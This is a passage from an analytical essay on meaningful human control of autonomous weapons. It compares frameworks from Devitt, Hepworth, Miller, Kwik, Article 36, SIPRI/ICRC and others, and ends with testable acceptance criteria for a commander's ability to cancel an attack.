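None of the nine headings covers when the directive lapses or when the device must refer back to a person. Devitt does say that a directive governs a specified period, and that subordinates near the device may have a duty to watch it and step in. She also describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. But the commander in the radar search would still have to write the clauses. They might end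 the authority to attack at four o'clock, or as soon as headquarters cancels the helicopter flight, and require the aircraft to seek confirmation before attacking a radar that has moved. Devitt leaves such details to each state, and notes that Australia, her case study, had not committed to the idea.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical original, have a poor record. They have been of some use for dementia patients, and for elderly patients in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, but a large body of evidence does not link them to outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors rarely manage to discuss the possible combinations of illness and treatment in enough depth, and clinical conditions change quickly. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a device to a few functions, and that the device won't depart from the agreement. The first point is helpful, but the second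 is less so, because the main trouble in hospitals is that circumstances change, and a device that sticks to its instructions may make that problem worse.

The analogy has two further weaknesses. A relative or doctor can interpret a care directive in light of what has happened since it was written, but nobody can do this for an aircraft that is out of contact. Also, unlike a patient, who decides about their own body, a commander decides about the people in the village. Devitt concedes that commanders have less at stake than patients, but says they still risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been part of something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't give the villagers a say in the decision.

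### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" differently. In Devitt's framework, planners write out the permitted actions for a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander state an intent and some limits, and let the machine choose its actions. Turning the intent into something software can process is a separate design problem.

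They propose command as a replacement for meaningful human control, which they define as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed and independence that make autonomy useful, and that it relies on a steady data link, which an enemy can jam. They add that because armed forces already assign responsibility through command, a standard based on an individual operator's control of the machine suits them poorly.

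This argument is persuasive against a rule that someone must watch the device at every moment, but few of the positions in the Geneva talks go that far. Both the ICRC and the British delegation accept controls that people set in advance. Hepworth and colleagues list training, thorough testing and an accountability framework among the usual elements of meaningful human control, and a commander also needs all of those. Command still requires a data link, because one of their requirements is that commander and machine communicate in both directions. A commander needs less bandwidth than a pilot with a joystick, but orders, back-briefs and reports still have to get through.

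Their casualty evacuation story shows how they would divide the work. Enemy air defences rule out a medical flight, so the commander decides to use the uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, from a fast one over open ground to a slow, well-hidden one that might exhaust its power, and estimates the travel time, exposure and risk of mechanical failure for each. The commander tries out different trade-offs and picks the middle route. On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its limit. The vehicle reports the change to the commander, who agrees. The fallen tree and the unapproved detour come later in the story.

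| Stage | Who acts, in their summary | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Commander | Chooses the vehicle for the evacuation |
| Planning | Commander and vehicle | Commander sets limits and risk thresholds; vehicle develops options |
| Execution | Vehicle | Monitors the battle, terrain and casualty, and adapts |
| Transition | Vehicle | Hands over the casualty and reviews the mission |

The summary leaves the commander out of the execution stage, even though in the story the commander reads the messages and approves the detour. A staff that copied this division might not assign anyone to read the messages. In the last stage, the vehicle reviews its own performance. Its log is useful evidence, but if the soldier had died on the way, the commander who must answer for the death would want somebody else to examine it.

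Hepworth and colleagues also allow a machine to split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. In that case the commander has not chosen all the devices doing the work, and may have no test evidence for some of them.

They revise Bunker's assessment upwards on the principles of mission command. Mutual trust stays at "no", although they think the commander's one-way confidence in the vehicle may be enough. Risk acceptance stays at "yes". Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all move from "yes and no" to "yes", two of them with a qualification. Shared understanding means the machine has a working model of the mission, its aims and its constraints. Initiative is "functionally bounded", which in the story means the machine combines known actions to deal with an event nobody programmed for.

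These upgrades rest mainly on a fictional story, in which the vehicle interprets the commander's intent correctly because the plot requires it. Elsewhere in the paper, Hepworth and colleagues say that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that the machine's side has no agreed definition. An assessor could hardly certify a device for a quality that nobody has defined. They also describe a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has bonded with him, but it follows him because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to familiar data. An assessor could mistake a similar quirk for initiative. The revised ratings are therefore more useful as goals for designers than as findings about machines.

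### Control that varies with the device and the place

In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. He derives three requirements for the design of an autonomous weapon. Commanders must be able to understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. They must be able to restrict at least where and when it operates. They must also be able to investigate why it did something unexpected.

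Beyond that minimum, the amount of control depends on the case. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks but sometimes mistakes civilian vehicles for them. If it makes far fewer mistakes than a person would, the commander may need few controls. If it does slightly worse than a person, the commander can limit it to stretches of road far from towns at hours when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander may also have to mark areas where it must not fire. If the weapon can't tell tanks from civilian vehicles on city streets, a person has to approve or supervise its attacks.

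The setting matters as much as the device. Suppose tests show that the weapon mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a tank. It would average one such mistake every 100 days on a back road with ten trucks a day, but two a day on a main road with 2,000.

American experience fits this pattern. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two weapons at opposite ends of the range. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat on the deep ocean floor, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it, but no civilians were at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS was a small munition that could search 62 square miles for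 missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared that the risk of hitting the wrong target grew too high as the search got larger or longer. A data link would have helped, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

Miller also addresses what happens if the weapon loses contact. If a mission is lawful only with supervision, the commander must instruct the weapon to stop attacking when the link fails. Otherwise, the weapon may continue. If it can't take such instructions, the commander must plan as though nobody will be supervising it. For the radar search, the commander would therefore need to decide before take-off whether the search would still be lawful if the link failed in the first minute.

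Miller's model is less precise about the threshold. He compares the weapon's error rate with a person's, but doesn't say how much worse the weapon may be before each further control becomes necessary. He also expects commanders who get this wrong to be punished under the doctrine of superior responsibility, which fits devices badly. But his three design requirements don't depend on that doctrine, and an engineer could test a weapon against each.

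### Who may launch, and on what conditions

Devitt and Miller say little about which officer may send out a device. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) tries to answer this question for American forces. He complains that the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but contains no instructions on what a commander should do before using an autonomous weapon. He proposes four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

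To certify people, one organisation would take charge of doctrine and training, and operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and evaluated simulated missions. Deveraux would let decision authority vary with the theatre and the weapon. A division or joint task force might control the most controversial systems, those that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. He warns that reserving every launch for the most senior officials would make a tactical weapon too cumbersome to use.

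Restrictions come partly from general policy and partly from a checklist that the staff completes for each mission. The checklist covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets in each phase of the operation, and how long the system may operate without human contact. On it, the staff also gives the tactical reason for using such a weapon, such as poor communications or a lack of air support. For accountability, units would report how they used the weapons, investigators with technical expertise would examine incidents, and a database like the one for aviation accidents would spread the lessons.

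The checklist would help in the radar search. Deveraux regards hunting air defences as the most straightforward mission of this kind because their radars have distinctive signatures. Ranking weapons by how controversial they are might therefore leave the decision with a fairly junior commander. The ranking wouldn't reveal the village, so the staff would have to notice it when they drew the engagement area.

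His account of authority is more doubtful. He argues that a human is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. But this is equally true of a landmine, so it can't distinguish good control from bad. He then proposes that a trained and certified staff's planning of a lawful engagement counts as the appropriate level of human judgement. This builds on CNAS's sixth principle, which treats the standard as met if the weapon's choice of target is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

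The principle makes sense for a munition that scatters forty small warheads over a column of tanks. Each warhead picks its own tank within seconds, and nobody could supply forty operators to approve the attacks. It is much less clear that the principle makes sense for a two-hour search, because the commander doesn't yet know whether each attack will be lawful. The procedure could also turn into box-ticking, a danger Devitt sees in medical consent. Staff could complete every item on a checklist without anyone asking whether two hours is too long.

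Deveraux prefers forbidding certain targets to listing the permitted ones. Policy might rule out attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and leave the rest to the commander's assessment. He thinks a short list of permitted targets would make the weapons less useful. But it would be safer, because a list of forbidden targets leaves anything the planners overlook open to attack. Older American weapons used a list of permitted targets. According to CNAS, their software compared each potential target with a library of approved ones and did not attack anything missing from it.

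### Can a commander authorise what nobody foresaw?

In all these frameworks, the commander authorises actions before knowing the circumstances in which the device will take them. Critics can object that nobody consents to what they have not foreseen. On this view, a commander who approves attacks on radars in open country has not, in any morally relevant sense, approved an attack on a radar that has since moved next to a school, even if the order's wording covers it.

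Military experience gives the objection some weight. Devitt herself quotes the Prussian field marshal Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. People can abandon a failing plan, whereas a device under a directive can only do what the directive allows.

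Devitt replies that people should authorise only what they can foresee. This worked for CAPTOR because little changes on the ocean floor that would affect the decision. On land, the device may not detect that it has left the conditions its planners had in mind. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits the model, and may be no guide to what is there. Researchers have compared making a system detect its own unreliability to problems that may have no general solution. An instruction to "call a person if anything unexpected happens" is therefore weak, since the device may not detect that an event is unexpected. Triggers that it can measure, such as elapsed time, position, loss of contact or munitions used, are more dependable.

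Hepworth and colleagues rely on the commander's intent to cover situations for which the commander gave no specific authority. Mission command is supposed to work this way between people, and this is the natural lesson of Goose Green. With a machine, it means that software improvises in exactly those situations. They accept that the machine's actions may not always be predictable, and propose to shape its constraints and preferences instead. As with the detour, this unpredictability is easier to accept in an ambulance than in a weapon, because a weapon can usually hold its fire without endangering civilians.

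That is why Miller's instruction to stop attacking when the link fails is the best of the replies for weapons. But an enemy could suspend the attacks by jamming the link, and the rescue helicopter might then face working radars. The instruction also covers only surprises that happen while the link is down. If villagers flee into the search area while the link is working, their safety depends on someone at headquarters noticing them.

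Miller and CNAS also point out that any weapon can behave unexpectedly. A satellite-guided bomb may go astray because of a fault nobody could have predicted. Miller thinks the commander has probably not broken the law if it was reasonable to rely on the bomb, but must then have the incident investigated and prevent it from happening again. He adds that an autonomous weapon's unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time. CNAS similarly holds that people must take responsibility for any significant uncertainty about how an attack will unfold.

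This settles who has to act after an accident, but it doesn't protect the people harmed in the first one. The comparison with a bomb is also too favorable to autonomous weapons, because a bomb, like an artillery shell, leaves little time for the surroundings to change. Complex software may also fail in a new way each time, so every failure is arguably the first of its kind. To tell whether two failures have the same cause, investigators need to know why the system acted as it did. Miller accepts this and says that without AI whose decisions people can review, commanders would have to restrict these weapons severely or give them up.

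The objection counts against authorisations that last long enough for the facts to change, in places where civilians may appear. It doesn't rule out all advance authorisation, since an artillery fire plan is also authorised in advance. None of these works reports a trial in which commanders wrote such an authorisation and then judged what a device did with it, so the only evidence from practice comes from hospitals, and it is discouraging. A cautious commander could still approve thirty minutes of attacks at a time instead of two hours, and have someone check the village before each renewal. If the link failed, the authority to attack would run out within half an hour.

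## What do frameworks of human control require the commander to know and be able to do?

Campaigners, lawyers and engineers who write about meaningful human control start from a worry about the device and ask what role people must keep when it selects the targets. They use the phrase to demand that people have enough knowledge of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. Nobody has settled how much is enough, but most of these writers list conditions. An assessor can ask what would show that a commander has met each one.

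### Article 36 sets the terms

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, the group's original report named three elements: information, action and accountability. The people planning an attack need to know about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must then start the attack by a positive action.

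The group's 2016 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, rests on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, doesn't control the machine in any substantial sense. The paper proposes four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
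- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces the weapon and the information

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explain these elements in a way an assessor could use. A technology is transparent if its operator can question it about its goals and reasoning through an interface built for a practical user rather than an ideal one in a laboratory. A developer's explanation of an attack would therefore not be enough if the operator on shift couldn't follow it. Action is timely if a person starts the device while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene,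 and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. That is realistic for missile defence, but an automatic cut-out could then satisfy the condition with nobody watching.

Article 36 adds a rule of thumb that a commander has less control when an operation covers a larger area or lasts longer, because people come and go and the commander's own intent may change. The rule applies only when comparing equally complex environments, since a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

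Article 36 wants human control over "individual attacks". It accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but says an attack must have limits in space, time and concept. Without them, a commander could approve a large operation with a single judgement, even if some of the strikes within it would be unlawful on their own. A commander does not meet this condition if the device moves from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. But Article 36 doesn't specify where one attack ends, and it concedes that each of its elements of human control still needs a test of sufficiency.

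### Conditions drawn from psychology

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, derives a stricter list from research on human reasoning. He wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics concerned about military robots. He starts from the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt and invents explanations, so an observer may mistake farm workers loading tools onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. It also ignores missing evidence, so an observer may assume that a man firing a rifle is hostile without checking whether he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

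Deliberate thinking can correct these mistakes, but it needs time and attention. Sharkey concludes that a commander or operator should:

- have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack
- be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning
- take an active mental part in the attack
- have enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects
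- have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly

An exercise could test most of these. Staff could send people playing civilians into the target area and see whether the commander notices. They could plant false targets among the real ones and see whether the operator rejects them and can explain why. They could also measure how long trained officers need to assess each target, compare that with the time the system allows, and check whether an order to abort takes effect before the device fires.

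No commander has ever had "full" awareness, and Sharkey's condition, taken literally, would rule out a good deal of ordinary artillery fire. A more workable reading is that the commander must know the facts that would make a particular attack wrong, such as who is near the target.

### Five levels, and when each is acceptable

Sharkey also ranks weapons on five levels by how a person and the software share the work. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, reuse his levels with slight changes but are more willing to let the level vary.

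| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets; a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target; a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible as an agreed exception |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks; a person can abort | Unacceptable | Possible only for defence against objects |
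| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with human control, unless time and area are very narrow |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, and level 4 because a short time to veto leaves no time for doubt. Amoroso and Tamburrini share the concern about automation bias but think a uniform rule would be either too strict or too loose. A ban on all autonomy would rule out Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which hardly anyone considers unlawful. The Dutch government has proposed a much looser standard, under which commanders can exercise sufficient control while planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for known targets, but not for a device that searches for targets of opportunity among civilians.

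Under this framework, the level a case needs depends on whether people can still fill three roles. One is the *fail-safe actor*, who catches the mistakes that engineered safeguards miss. Machines and people make different mistakes, so a device that makes fewer than soldiers overall may still make one that any soldier would have avoided. For example, testers have induced vision software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. An assessor could introduce such an error in an exercise. The role is unfilled if the supervisor lacks the time or information to stop the attack.

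People must also serve as *accountability attractors*, meaning that if the weapon does something that would be a war crime, someone must meet the legal conditions for criminal responsibility. A commander who could not have predicted the device's behaviour has a good excuse, and its programmers may have one too. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving an order would bring it about and not giving the order would prevent it. The commander therefore needs confidence that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind, and may lack it in cluttered or fast-changing surroundings even if the device works perfectly.

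The last role is the *moral agency enactor*. A person must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies or property, because a machine is not a moral agent. Evidence of this would be that a named person intended the attack on this target and can give reasons for it. If an inquiry finds only someone who switched the device on, the condition was probably not met.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states use if-then rules to match these roles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. For example, a weapon that only defends against objects in well-structured surroundings requires level 4, in which a person supervises it and can override it. Level 3 might be enough if people chose the targets during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.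 It might also be enough on the high seas or in deserts, where Amoroso and Tamburrini assume there are no civilians, although a commander would have reason to check for fishing crews and nomads. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm require stricter human control.

The default is level 1 or 2 for any weapon that states have not agreed to exempt. This is prudent, since a failure to agree leaves more human control in place. But states would first have to accept the default, and the Geneva talks have shown that they are far from doing so.

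The level can depend on the mission, as it did with the British Brimstone missile. An early version searched for targets on its own within a designated area. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini are less concerned about a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of enemy tanks among themselves. They count this as level 1 because a person has already chosen the whole line.

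### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interaction

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, argues that the user must nevertheless be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects and able to limit them. It proposes three kinds of control available to a commander.

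Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its target types, task, area, duration and effects, and include ways to deactivate it. A test team can check these controls by trying to make the weapon break them, for instance by placing a valid target just outside the permitted area.

Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. The commander either uses the weapon where there are no civilians or keeps them out for as long as it operates, with measures such as Miller's roadblocks. The evidence would be a recent survey of the area and a working cordon. An old map marked "uninhabited" would be a poor substitute.

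Controls through human-machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene. The supervisor has to recognise a problem and act on it before the strike, so a working video feed alone is weak evidence of control.

Boulanin and colleagues indicate when each kind of control is likely to suffice. If a weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature, the user may reasonably assume at launch that whatever fits the target profile will be a lawful target. For an object such as a bridge, whose status can change while the weapon is in flight, the user also needs real-time control over the surroundings. Where civilians live close to possible targets or circumstances change quickly, the commander needs limits on area and time together with live supervision. Boulanin and colleagues think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

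They also argue that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, since from that moment anyone or anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. In the radar search, the commander's duty to cancel or suspend the attack would therefore apply for the whole two hours, not only in the seconds before a strike.

The experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC consulted disagreed, much as Jensen and the ICRC do, over whether the law will always require a person's judgement, but both sides accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum in practice. A commander can therefore use the scheme before that disagreement is resolved. However, the scheme includes no figures for how long, how large or how well supervised an operation should be.

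### Kwik's synthesis

By 2022 there were dozens of such lists, and Kwik (2022) tried to combine them in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. He built on a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund, who compared definitions from states, international organisations and campaign groups and found six recurring elements: control of the context, understanding of the weapon, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability.

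Kwik then gathered statements from 2013 to 2021 that described something as necessary for human control, or as contributing to it, and gave them all equal weight. He sorted them into Eklund's six categories, merging or splitting categories where the statements didn't fit, and ended up with five parts. To see how the parts depend on each other, he searched for phrases that signal cause and effect, such as "would require" or "can be achieved by". This gave him a sequence that roughly follows how armed forces plan attacks. The method shows what people asked for in that period, but it can't show whether a commander who does all of it will control the weapon.

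The central figure is the "deployer", the person who decides to use the device, usually a commander. The signs in the table are suggestions for an assessor and do not come from Kwik.

| Part | What the commander must know or do | Sign that it is met | Sign that it is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Understand the device, the surroundings and how they will affect each other | Predicts the device's response to new test cases | Knows its accuracy but not the test conditions |
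| Weaponeering | Decide whether to use this device at all | Staff compared alternatives and could have refused | Staff considered nothing else |
| Context control | Limit the device and the mission | Limits address the device's known weaknesses | Staff copied the limits from the last mission |
| Predictability | Foresee the likely results, including civilian harm | Forecasts made before launch prove accurate | Results keep surprising the staff |
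| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Records connect a person's knowledge and choices to the result | Nobody can reconstruct who knew what |

Awareness comes first because everything else depends on it. Kwik divides it into technical awareness of the device, contextual awareness of the place, and awareness of how the two interact. He repeats a well-known story about software that seemed good at telling enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. A commander who knew only its accuracy rate would have had no warning of this flaw. An artillery officer needs the third kind of awareness to understand how wind affects a shell, and a commander using an autonomous device must also understand how the enemy may try to confuse or hijack it. After the mission, the commander also has to find out what happened and why, so that the next cycle starts from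 better knowledge.

Weaponeering is the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target. Kwik considers it the most powerful form of control, because a commander who doubts the device can leave it behind. But a commander who has no other means of attack, or who is under orders to use the device, can hardly exercise this control.

Context control has three forms. The commander can adjust the device, for example by switching off learning during the mission or ordering it to fire only after someone fires on it. The commander can also limit where and when the device operates, or close the area to civilian traffic. Finally, a live link can let an operator receive information and step in. The live link is the only item on which Kwik found open opposition. Some of his sources treat it as essential, while others deny that the law requires it. Kwik keeps it in the framework without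 resolving the dispute.

Predictability and accountability result from the other parts of the framework, so they aren't separate tasks for the commander. Awareness and context control make the outcome predictable. Awareness and prediction also give the commander the knowledge that blame requires, and choosing the weapon and its limits causally links the commander to the harm. Kwik therefore thinks that accountability follows if a commander has done the rest properly. That claim is slightly too strong. His scheme would produce very good evidence against a commander who ignored a known fault, but one who was merely careless may still escape criminal conviction. A disaster may also happen despite the commander's care, with no individual at fault.

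The parts can also compensate for one another. A commander who understands a device poorly can restrict it more tightly, or decide not to use it. This is sensible, and armed forces already treat unfamiliar equipment this way, but the restriction has to address the particular gap in knowledge. If the commander in the radar search doesn't know whether the aircraft can distinguish a military radar from an airport's, and there is an airport in the area, moving the boundary to exclude the airport will help, but cutting the search from two hours to thirty minutes won't help much.

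Limits on a device can compensate for what the commander does not know about it only if the commander at least knows that the device obeys them. In earlier work with Tom van Engers, Kwik argued that a lack of transparency could by itself rule out any lawful use, which suggests that he also accepts some minimum requirement for knowledge. One peer reviewer's only criticism was that Kwik possibly underestimates how opaque artificial intelligence is. If so, commanders will need to impose tight limits or refuse to use a device more often than the framework implies.

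### Who makes the moral decision?

While Kwik concentrates on the deployer, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) spreads the work of control over everyone who deals with the device, and over a longer period. The paper, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, is for designers. Its central rule is that people make all the moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made.

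Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including physical integrity, safety and privacy. Refraining from action and delegating the decision to someone else also count. People can make such a decision before a machine carries it out. A guided torpedo that hits its target, for example, only completes a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship is harder to classify, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever its software identifies as a threat is harder still. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary, so experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

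An assessor could make that judgement less subjective by giving several officers the order and the sensor data and asking what the device should do. If they all agree and the device does what they say, it is probably carrying out their decision. If they disagree about what "threat" means, the software is settling a question the commander left open.

The rule also requires that people have the time, information and awareness to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a failure to meet this requirement to a self-driving car suddenly handing control to its driver on the motorway. The driver has no real chance to take over, but may be blamed for a fault in the design. A commander asked to approve a strike two seconds before it happens is in a similar position, and an assessor should count this requirement as unmet even though a person technically made the decision.

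Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised while it is happening. Prior control relies on older information but gives people time to think, which real-time control may not. They therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. A commander would then need to record which decisions are final at launch and which someone may have to reopen.

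Taken literally, however, their definition covers too much. They regard movement as a task that a machine can handle alone, but the fictional evacuation vehicle's detour affected a wounded soldier's chance of survival, so choosing the route was a moral decision by their definition. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, which would leave very little for a military vehicle to do on its own. The rule is more useful if mission planners list the decisions they regard as moral and then check that the device makes none of them.

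### Is software already human control?

All these lists assume that a commander loses some control when software selects the target, and must compensate for the loss. McFarland, a legal scholar, disputes this in *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on a blog that the ICRC hosts without endorsing its content. He argues that people write the software that determines when the weapon attacks, so the weapon follows a process that people defined unless it malfunctions. In his view, the choice between an autonomous weapon and a manual one is between a decision process that people wrote earlier and a decision that a person makes live.

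McFarland concludes that meaningful human control consists of whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. This will sometimes require close human involvement and sometimes require none after launch. Wood (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will.

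The argument usefully corrects the claim that machines take over decisions, and it is consistent with what van Diggelen and colleagues say about the torpedo. But it doesn't specify whose control the software expresses. The programmer may have worked for a manufacturer ten years earlier and never heard of the village beside the search area, while the commander knows about the village but didn't write the program. The software expresses the commander's control only if the commander knows what it will do there, so Kwik's conditions of awareness and prediction still apply.

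A reader of the post also asked whether a programmer's design choices really correspond to the weapon's assessment that a particular object is a military objective. Article 36 had already made a similar objection on legal grounds, arguing that the law requires people to judge an attack on a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, and that programming this judgement in advance abandons it.

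A commander needs to foresee how a device will behave in general and also to judge each particular attack. Suppose tests show that the aircraft's software identifies military radars correctly in 99 cases out of 100. The commander can then foresee how it will behave over many missions, but not whether it will make a mistake in tonight's search, perhaps because the nearby airport has just installed a radar that resembles a military one. The test team couldn't have known about the new radar, but the commander's staff could find out.

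The difference matters less in some settings, such as when a ship's defences fire only at incoming missiles and the crew knows that no aircraft are nearby. The general forecast then covers nearly everything a person would consider in the particular case, so McFarland's argument is strong. It is weakest when the device operates for hours in a place its programmers never saw.

Weapons that learn are a harder case for McFarland. Another reader asked how programmers could control what a weapon learns after they finish programming it. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict what it can learn and verify that every possible result stays within legal and ethical limits. But he acknowledged open questions, such as whether lawyers must review the weapon again each time it acquires a significant new behaviour. Until someone answers them, a commander has a reason to switch learning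 off during a mission, because learning may change the device from the one the test team examined.

McFarland doesn't claim to have answered every argument for human involvement. Concern for the dignity of the people autonomous weapons attack, or fear that these weapons make it easier to start a war, might justify a minimum human role. He would prefer to treat that role as a separate requirement, not as part of control. This separation helps an assessor because evidence that a device does what its commander intends can't show that a person took seriously the decision to kill.

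## How is a retained function turned into something that can be checked?

Demands such as "understand the device" or "be able to intervene" are sensible, but two honest assessors could look at the same aircraft and disagree about whether its commander meets them. Systems engineers handle vague demands by splitting them into parts small enough to test, and an assessor can treat a retained function in the same way:

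1. Name the function in words that describe an observable result. "Cancel the attack if circumstances change" is better than "human oversight", because an observer can see whether the attack stopped.
2. List the decisions the function contains, including any that someone must make before launch.
3. For each decision, state who holds the authority, what information they need, when they must decide by, and what happens if the information or the person is missing.
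4. Write an acceptance criterion for each component, giving the result, the conditions and how often the component must achieve it.
5. Choose the evidence.

A design inspection, in which engineers read the software and specifications, suits claims that something can never happen, such as a command releasing a weapon outside the boundary. Simulation can test rare combinations of events over thousands of runs, but the results depend on how accurate the simulated world is. A field trial tests real radios and sensors in real weather, but is seldom repeated often enough to reveal rare faults. To find out whether people notice a change and act on it, an assessor needs an exercise with real operators.

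### Cancelling an attack

In the radar search, Article 57 obliges the commander to arrange for the attack to be cancelled if the facts change. Before take-off, the commander has to decide which changes would require cancellation. The list might include a cancelled helicopter flight, villagers entering the search area, and a radar that moves or stops transmitting. To make this list, the commander needs the wider plan and a recent picture of the village, and should not launch the aircraft without both.

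During the flight, someone has to decide whether one of those changes has happened and whether to stop. The commander could leave both decisions to a duty officer at headquarters. It makes sense to let the duty officer suspend the attacks on suspicion alone but let only the commander resume them, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a wrong attack, except when the helicopter is already in the air. If the duty officer loses sight of the village or has to leave the desk, the attacks stop.

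The deadline for stopping an attack depends on the aircraft. If it takes 90 seconds from choosing a radar to releasing a weapon, and nobody can recall the weapon after release, then reporting, deciding, ordering and stopping must together take less than 90 seconds. The table, which uses invented figures, allows 70 seconds for these four steps.

| Component | Belongs to | Acceptance criterion | Evidence |
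|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chosen radar | Device and link | Report appears on the duty officer's screen within 5 seconds in 19 of 20 trials | Field trial |
| Recognise a listed change and order a stop | Operator | Duty officer sends the order within 50 seconds in 19 of 20 unannounced events | Exercise with real operators |
| Carry the order | Link | Order arrives within 5 seconds in 19 of 20 trials at the far edge of the area | Field trial |
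| Obey the order | Device | Aircraft makes its weapons safe within 10 seconds in 19 of 20 trials | Simulation, then field trial |
| Hold fire if the radar moves or stops transmitting | Device | No release in any test case | Simulation, then field trial |
| Hold fire if the link goes silent | Device | No release after 10 seconds of silence | Design inspection, then a trial with the link cut |
| Reject forged orders to resume | Device and link | No forged order succeeds | Design inspection and a simulated intrusion |
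| Confirm that the attack has stopped | All three | Duty officer correctly states what the aircraft is doing | Exercise with real operators |

Writing the criteria can show that the duty officer lacks necessary information. The officer can learn that villagers have entered the area only if someone or something is watching the village, and the aircraft may be miles away looking for radars. Even if the device, the operator and the link all work perfectly, they may not supply this information, so the commander needs an observer on the ground or a second aircraft.

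The division also shows who has to fix a failure. If duty officers take 80 seconds to decide, a faster radio won't help much. The designers would have to lengthen the 90-second period, or the commander would have to stop claiming that a person can cancel an individual attack.

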